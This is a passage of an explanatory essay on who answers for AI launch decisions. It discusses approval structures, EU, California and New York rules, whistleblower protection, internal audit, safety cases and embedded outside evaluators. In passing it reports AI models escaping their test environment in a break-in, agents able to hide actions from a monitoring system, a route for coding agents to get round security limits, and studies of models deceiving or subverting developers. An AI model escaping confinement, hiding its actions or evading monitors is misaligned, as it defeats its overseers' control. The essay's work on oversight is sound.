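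In an AI company, the people most likely to get this treatment are the evaluator whose test missed a dangerous ability, the engineer who got a network setting wrong and the employee who dismissed an alarm. Before the Hugging Face break-in came to light, for instance, OpenAI's responders made a serious mistake by advising against stopping the suspicious activity. But an inquiry that ended with the responders would leave out whoever decided that research models could do without the safeguards that customers' models had.

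A head of safety is also at risk if the company makes that person responsible for preventing harm but lets someone else set the launch date. The concept has limits, though, because a manager with real power can also claim to have had no control over the outcome. It therefore matters what each person could have stopped.

### One decider or several?

If so many people share in a decision that it's unclear who is to blame, the obvious remedy is to have one named person make it. In 2010 an oil rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. According to Thompson, the crew didn't know at the time who was in charge. A single decision-maker avoids such confusion and can act quickly. That person also has a strong reason to read the evidence carefully, because they can't shift the blame to anyone else.

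But making someone responsible for a decision doesn't remove the pressure to launch. Thompson describes a US agency that had to promote offshore drilling and also keep it safe, and he thinks promotion would have tended to take priority even if all its officials had been honest. The government split the agency up after the BP spill. An AI company's chief executive who decides on launches has much the same two duties. And if thousands of people could die, holding someone accountable afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing the harm. The chief executive might lose their job, but that penalty would be far too small for the harm done.

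The alternative is to require a second person's consent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive approves 20% of dangerous models, and that a second person with a veto independently approves 20% too. Only 4% of dangerous models would then get past both of them (0.2 × 0.2). But a second veto also blocks more safe models. If each person independently blocks 10% of safe models, together they block 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

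A defender of the single decider would reply that people check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too, which could cancel the benefit of a second signature. If each signer then misses 45% of dangerous models, together they approve about 20%, the same as one careful person alone.

That objection is serious, but it applies mainly when two people do the same job and sign the same form. It is weaker if one person has to justify going ahead and the other has to justify agreeing or refusing, with both sets of reasons on record. Thompson concedes that his own remedy creates more hands, but with "more precisely defined responsibilities". The policy that Anthropic had until February 2026 came fairly close to such a division of responsibility, since two named office-holders had to decide together.

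Whether a veto is worth the extra refusals depends on the decision. A veto makes sense for publishing a model's weights, because publication is nearly impossible to reverse and wrongly approving it is much worse than wrongly refusing it. When someone wants to stop a training run that is behaving strangely, requiring a second signature would only waste time.

### What the European rules require

Everyone discussed so far answers to someone inside the company, but in the European Union an official can also ask for an account of the decision. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may also show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code,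 and Meta refused.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, or have a model recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code's chapter on safety and security, which is available in English as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

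- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership.** Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks this work, and must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit or someone similar tells the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

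This division deals with the conflict of interest quite well. The people who create a risk can't pass it to the safety team, and the executive who checks them has no product to launch. The company must also give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission will presume that a company has defined responsibilities clearly if it follows the scheme in a way that suits its risks, but the company may also try to show this with a different arrangement.

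None of the four roles includes the authority to make the final decision. The code requires a company to determine whether a model's risk is acceptable, but the company follows its own procedures for approvals. It could therefore leave the final decision to its chief executive, as OpenAI does, and still comply with the code.

The code requires a company to be able to show the Commission's AI Office, on request, its "key decisions" about assessing and reducing systemic risk. If Calder sold its model in Europe and had signed the code, an official could later ask why one week of testing had been enough. But Calder wouldn't need to have the whole record ready, because the code lets a company compile this information when the office asks for it. By then people know how things turned out, which may change how they remember their reasons.

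A company must report serious incidents quickly, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also has to analyse the root cause, including which mitigations failed, but it doesn't have to report who approved those mitigations. Unless it asked, the AI Office could learn that Calder's filter had failed without learning that anyone had shortened its testing.

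Officials also have to be able to judge the answers. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had found the staff there exceptional, but too few and always busy with urgent deadlines.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, in September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

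The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance practices that make sure all this happens. The statute lets the company choose who reviews the mitigations and who decides.

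SB 53 therefore mainly turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

This arrangement has the awkward side effect of making precise promises riskier for a company than vague ones. A company that writes that two named officers must approve every launch breaks the law if it launches without approval from both, but it is hard to see how a company could violate a rule that leaves the matter to an "appropriate governance function". The framework that OpenAI has designated for SB 53 is its newer rulebook, which says a model "may be approved" without specifying who approves it. Lawyers could dispute whether the older *Preparedness Framework*, which the newer one mentions for more detail, is also enforceable.

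SB 53 fixes one of the problems from 2025. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model, so it can't publish the safety report three weeks later. Calling a public launch "experimental" probably wouldn't exempt it, because the only exception is for giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

The law also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, so officials can use them to follow what a company does before release, but customers and journalists can't.

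Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the term is defined narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face break-in met neither condition. The European code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, seems to fit the break-in much better.

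Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If Calder had annual revenue of $10 billion, it could be fined at most $1 million for a single violation in California and up to $300 million in the EU.

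New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later violation from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

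New York differs more in who enforces its law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The law firm Davis Polk adds that this office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement. The department already regulates banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules require a firm's most senior executive to sign a yearly statement about compliance. It may want to ask AI companies for something similar, though the act would have to give it the authority to do so.

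SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, which is the subject that Illinois's SB 315 takes up.

| Rules | In force | What they require about who decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Under the code, four defined responsibilities, but no set decision-maker | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
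| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The company describes its own governance and follows it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's law; a state office can make further rules | $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal government has relied on a promise that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". In Bovens's terms, the accord might create a forum that asks questions, but a company that answered badly would probably face only embarrassment.

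### Could OpenAI's Irish board stop a model?

OpenAI answers to these authorities through OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and, in the EU, through its Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee the risks there.

On paper, the Irish directors have real power. OpenAI identifies their company as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, so the Commission would fine that company for a breach. Directors who thought a model broke EU rules could presumably refuse to offer it there, with good legal reason.

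The directors in Dublin probably couldn't keep refusing if the parent company objected. Irish law generally lets a company's owners remove its directors by majority vote, and the owner here is the OpenAI group. A refusal in Dublin also wouldn't stop OpenAI from training the model, using it internally or releasing it in the United States. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, before any question of European sales arose.

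It is also unclear what the Irish directors would know. OpenAI's promise to show them material changes in its rulebook doesn't cover test results or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The public version doesn't set out the code's four roles individually. It mentions internal governance practices and compliance reviews but doesn't name a person for any of them. The full version may include more detail, since OpenAI describes the public one as a summary.

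The Irish board might delay a European launch, and a refusal would be awkward for OpenAI because the European Commission would certainly ask about it. But I'd be surprised if the board ever overruled OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for long.

### How employees can raise concerns

Regulators get most of their information about a company from the company itself. Their only other source may be an employee who knows that an executive dismissed a warning, but in 2024 many former OpenAI employees believed they couldn't speak out.

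In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign anyway.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove he had read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not hold them to it.

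California's SB 53 now protects some of the people in the chain. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it should cover an evaluator like Ines. A company may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and it may not punish them for doing so.

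If a company dismisses such an employee, they only have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them even without the report. This is a good rule because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss an inconvenient employee.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update on what has happened since. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. That gives evaluators a legal route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. OpenAI's staff could have used it if they had thought leadership was misleading the board's committee.

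The protection has gaps, though. The legislature's analysis shows that lawmakers removed contractors from it, and it presumably doesn't cover people who test models for an outside organisation either. The new rules also don't protect staff who talk to journalists, so a company could still ask them not to criticise it in public, as OpenAI did, as long as it left them free to go to the authorities.

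SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off couldn't have shown a danger on that scale. An employee can instead report that the company broke its own framework, but only if the framework's rules are specific enough to show a violation. Vague rules about who decides therefore weaken the position of whistleblowers as well as regulators.

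Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks the law falls short but credits it with giving employees a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices about these rights. The notices may do more good than they seem to, because evaluators won't rely on protections they don't know about.

In Europe, the code gives examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and a policy of not retaliating against people who inform the authorities. The experts who led the drafting wrote that legal protection for whistleblowers was limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for them. The Commission opened one in November 2025, and the EU's general law protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

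Companies can go further than the law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff the updated policy on reporting violations of its rules, and in the same month it replaced most of those rules. Employees gained more ways to report a violation, but the new rules were harder for the company to break.

### Does anyone answer personally?

None of these AI laws makes a named individual liable for a mitigation decision. California and New York penalize the developer, and the EU penalizes the provider. Other laws can still apply to individuals. Directors may have to answer in a Delaware court if they consciously ignored warnings, and an executive who lies to investors or investigators can be prosecuted. But an executive who sincerely misjudges a risk and launches a dangerous model would probably pay nothing, even if the company had to pay.

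British banks work under a stricter system, the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of his or her responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager before he or she starts the job. When the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager can also go to prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

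Under such a regime, Calder would need a document, written before the launch, that made someone answerable for testing the filter. The chief executive could still cut the second week, but she would have to show that one week was a reasonable precaution. Asking whether the precaution was reasonable is more useful than asking whether she caused the hospital shutdown.

It might also make executives too cautious, or put good people off the job. A written statement can still name the wrong person. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many couldn't get into their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the main supplier was prepared. He is the only person regulators are known to have fined over the failure, although a law firm's inquiry had also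 criticised the board for not asking enough questions.

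## Which changes would make the chain more reliable?

Carlos Abarca was fined five years after TSB's move, too late to help the bank's customers. The fine may make other managers more careful, but TSB had needed someone to find out before the move whether the supplier was ready. Most proposals for repairing the chain of accountability in AI companies likewise aim to catch problems before they cause harm.

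### Three lines of defence

Many banks divide the work of controlling risk into "three lines of defence". The people who run the business form the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk managers and compliance officers form the second, which advises the business and checks on it. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, describes how AI companies could adopt this structure.

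At Calder, the first line would include the researchers who train the model, the engineers who build the filter and the managers who want to sell the product. Ines and the head of safety would belong to the second line, as long as they don't report to anyone who runs research or products. An internal auditor, who wouldn't test the model, might go through the last six launches and check whether Ines's findings reached the advisory group intact and whether the directors learned of any shortened tests.

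Checks like these might have exposed some of the failures at Microsoft and OpenAI. An auditor who compared Microsoft's live trials with the Deployment Safety Board's completed reviews would have noticed that the trial in India lacked one. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked which research jobs were running without monitoring. Neither check requires the auditor to judge how dangerous a model is.

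The second line is hard to keep independent in an AI company, because the people who understand a model best are usually the ones building it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, reported that OpenAI had merged safety and research in 2026 under Mia Glaese, its Vice President of Research and Safety, who reports to the chief research officer. Safety staff who work close to training can influence a model early, but the merger also puts one executive in charge of both the research and the people who check it, which the European code's scheme rules out.

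The three-lines model didn't protect British banks in the 2008 financial crisis. Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. A company can still use the three lines to find jobs that nobody is doing. But calling Calder's head of safety the second line would achieve little if the product managers could still ignore her.

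### An auditor who reports to the board

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that an audit team could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. At OpenAI, such a team would let the board's committee rely less on leadership's reports.

The American telecoms company WorldCom shows how such a team can work. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which made it look profitable. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee, who didn't work for the chief financial officer, and within weeks WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false entries. By then the fraud had been running for more than a year.

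Broader evidence also supports this. Matthew Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found less misconduct by managers in companies with better internal audit. This could be partly because honest managers are more willing to pay for good auditors.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors recognise bad practice. Capture is a real danger. In Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg's survey of North American chief audit executives for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), 55% said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding.

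A board can make it harder for executives to influence the chief auditor by hiring the auditor itself, setting the auditor's pay and meeting the auditor without executives in the room. Finding auditors with the right skills is more difficult, because few know how a reinforcement learning run works. But an auditor needs much less expertise to check whether a required review took place than to judge whether it reached the right answer, so a company could start by having auditors check that reviews took place.

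### What experts recommended, and how companies score

Schuett and colleagues (2023) also asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what the developers of the most advanced AI should do, and 51 replied (*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*). On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements in the survey, including one calling for an internal audit team. Several measures, including risk assessments before deployment and third-party audits, each had 98% agreement. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly on average than the others.

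That was a striking amount of agreement for 2023, and it makes it harder for a company to call such measures eccentric. But because every idea in the survey was popular, the results don't show which ones a company should adopt first. It is also easy to agree that companies "should" do something when the question leaves out the trade-offs.

More recent ratings compare what companies do, or at least what they have disclosed. A panel of experts graded seven companies for the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company did better than a C+ in the December edition either.

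The panel relied on public information and questionnaires that the companies filled in themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI listed the organisations that had tested its o3 model. Grades based on such evidence can put pressure on a company that has no policy, but they are much less useful for checking whether the chief executive followed the advisers' recommendation on the last launch.

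### Written dissent

NASA now has a formal procedure for dissent. An engineer who kept silent on the call before the Challenger launch could today put an objection in writing and take it to higher management.

The shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006 shows how much this can change. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed the launch because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait at the space station for rescue. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the top officials in 1986, he knew what his experts feared, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk.

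An AI company could attach each adviser's view to the advisory group's recommendation and let the lead evaluator send the board's committee one page that nobody else may edit. A chief executive who departed from the advice would have to explain why in writing. OpenAI doesn't require a record of dissent within its Safety Advisory Group, and the quarterly staff reports under California's law might not reach directors until after a launch.

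A company probably won't gain much by appointing a different employee each month to argue against the launch. Real disagreement seems to do more good. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when a member really disagreed than when someone only played the role of dissenter.

Company lawyers will dislike this procedure because a written objection can become evidence in court after an accident. Directors may also prefer not to receive one, because they can be liable under Delaware law for consciously ignoring warnings. Their reluctance is a good reason to make the procedure compulsory. If the evaluator's page goes to the committee before every launch, nobody has to decide whether a worry is serious enough to put in writing. An evaluator who has to complete the sentence "The best reason not to launch is..."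 also can't avoid bad news by leaving it out.

### Having to explain how you decided

A written record also changes how people think, though not always for the better. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they'll have to justify it to an audience that:

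- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate answer
- cares about how they reach a decision more than about a particular outcome
- knows the subject reasonably well
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it. If they have to justify a decision only after committing to it, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

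In *Deescalation Strategies*, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students decide whether to put more money into a product that had done badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision were less inclined to invest more than those who expected to be judged on the result. A person who will be judged on the result has a reason to keep hoping that a failing project will recover. A chief executive who has spent a year and a lot of money on a model is in a similar position when its tests go badly.

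An advisory group in an AI company meets few of the conditions. Its members know that the chief executive would like to launch, and at OpenAI leadership appoints them. The company could have each member write down a judgement before the group meets and before the chief executive states a preference. The board's committee could announce in advance which questions it will ask about every decision, such as what evidence would have changed the decision. A committee with a member like Paul Christiano would also meet the condition of knowing the subject.

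A larger study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those who answered only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing their knowledge.

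The forecasters could learn from their results because they answered many questions and found out the answers. A company that decides on a few major launches a year, and hopes never to see a catastrophe, gets hardly any feedback on its biggest decisions. It gets plenty on smaller predictions, such as the test forecast that Calder's evaluators got wrong. Calder could track how accurate those predictions are and how soon after each launch someone breaks a filter. It could judge the chief executive's decisions to accept risk by the reasoning behind them.

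### Safety cases that someone else has to approve

A safety case requires a company to set out that reasoning so that other people can challenge it. At Calder, the top claim might be that a general release won't make attacks on hospitals noticeably easier. This could rest on the narrower claims that the filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests and that monitoring catches the rest in time. The results of two weeks of attempts to break the filter would support the claim about the filter. If the chief executive cut this testing to one week, the owner of the safety case would have to change the argument, and a reviewer could see which claim had lost support. The people who want to launch would also bear the burden of proof.

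OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly do this for reinforcement learning runs. Several senior leaders should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

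OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of its agents' actions, The Indian Express reported. Investigators could then compare the safety case with what happened.

The vetoes are a bigger step than they may seem, because the *Preparedness Framework* gives OpenAI's safety advisers no veto over launches. But The Indian Express noted that the new guidelines don't apply to internal or external deployment. If OpenAI followed both documents as written, the head of safety could veto a training run but not the release of the finished model.

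The safety case's authors and reviewers are also not fully separate. Research heads and vice presidents are among both those who answer for the safety case and those who review it, so one person might do both. OpenAI could fix this by requiring that at least one person with a veto had no part in the run and has a bonus that doesn't depend on it.

An independent reviewer of a safety case is of little use without the time and the incentive to read it closely. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written its safety case, and a second company, QinetiQ, was supposed to provide independent advice on it. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems had left many hazards unresolved and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The company had assumed that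 the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and QinetiQ failed to challenge its work properly.

With AI, even a careful reviewer may not know what good evidence looks like. OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards". *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends them to both self-regulating companies and governments, but also discusses what must happen before they are ready. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues likewise think safety cases could demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but list open questions about the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate "nascent".

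Austin Long, a PhD student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, goes further in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He writes that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions under which they expect it to operate. He doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a very capable AI, because it requires answering unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave. The Hugging Face break-in gives his view some support, since the models left the environment in which OpenAI had meant to confine them.

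That is a good reason not to treat a finished safety case as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to write one, because the company will decide whether to launch with or without it. If nobody can support the claim that monitoring would catch a deceptive model, the safety case should say so, and the chief executive should at least have to read that before accepting the risk.

OpenAI seems to have started using safety cases. It named them as an example of the "new processes" it had introduced by November, and it acknowledged that the stricter requirements slow its releases.

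### Outside evaluators inside the company

With all the changes described so far, the company's own staff still produce the evidence. Reviewers who rely on the same report all lack whatever information it leaves out, so a second source of evidence can help more than another reviewer.

Outside testers used to have limited access to AI models, but that has improved. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and nobody formally expected the results to inform a launch. METR later said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it hadn't audited either model. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside testers early versions of a model as well as the final candidates for launch, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside testers used their own methods to examine GPT-5 for risks such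 as deception and cyberattacks.

Someone who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors work or whether staff switched them off. METR began to look at companies as a whole in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, developers shared internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish.

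An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company, with access to its code, records and staff. OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get round security limits. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two nonprofits hadn't verified this.

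This evaluation is the best direct evidence for embedding evaluators, because two people found serious flaws in only three weeks. But the public learned little about those flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else received a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

The time outside investigators get on site also matters. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

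### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

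- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

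A separate rule covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's evaluators. Suppose an engineer mentions that his team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Withholding hearsay is reasonable because the engineer could be wrong, but the rule also gives OpenAI a say in whether the public learns something true that its own staff have revealed.

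Evaluators may also have trouble reaching employees. OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo's team can talk to, and if anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

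The other three agreements are narrower or less clear. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Zvi notes that METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. To Zvi, Goodfire's help for OpenAI's researchers looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators may ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they were checking.

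Companies also have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who works with several competing developers could carry valuable ideas from one to another, even by accident. That can justify withholding some code from evaluators, but it is a poor reason to screen conversations about whether a safety rule was followed.

Three former members of OpenAI's safety staff were more critical. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Former employees in a dispute with a company aren't neutral witnesses, but the published terms support them on the main point, because an employee can talk to any colleague and read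 Slack. The dismissals may also make remaining staff more careful about what they tell outsiders, even when the agreements allow them to share it.

The largest gap in the chain of accountability is that, as Zvi observes, none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Apollo may discover that a monitor misses deceptive reasoning, but it won't find out whether an executive knew this and launched the model anyway. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro. An evaluator with access to past decisions could have tested that allegation without a lawsuit. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest to filling this gap, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results influence its release decisions.

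### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its own programme in October 2026 and gave METR considerably more freedom. Earlier that month both companies had reportedly sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Terms | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
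|---|---|---|
| People | Six, for four months | Six |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Off limits | Whatever isn't in the agreed scope | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
| Staff | Pre-approved; others through OpenAI | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
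| Publication | OpenAI may request removals and must confirm what staff said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow removals, which METR may publicly question |

The column on the right applies only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

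METR's remit at Anthropic also covers the company's practices and incidents, so it could report that a manager had skipped a required review. METR's website lists its reviews of two other sections of the August report, published on 20 October and 5 November. Those reviews came too late to affect the decisions Anthropic made in August based on the report, but they can influence the next report.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic picked METR and could presumably end the agreement.

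Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics fear conflicts of interest like those in accounting, and that some want states to do the assessments instead. METR reduces the problem by accepting no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). It still needs to stay on good enough terms with the companies to be invited back.

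An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors can matter. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms mostly reported readings just below the limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and for other inspectors to repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

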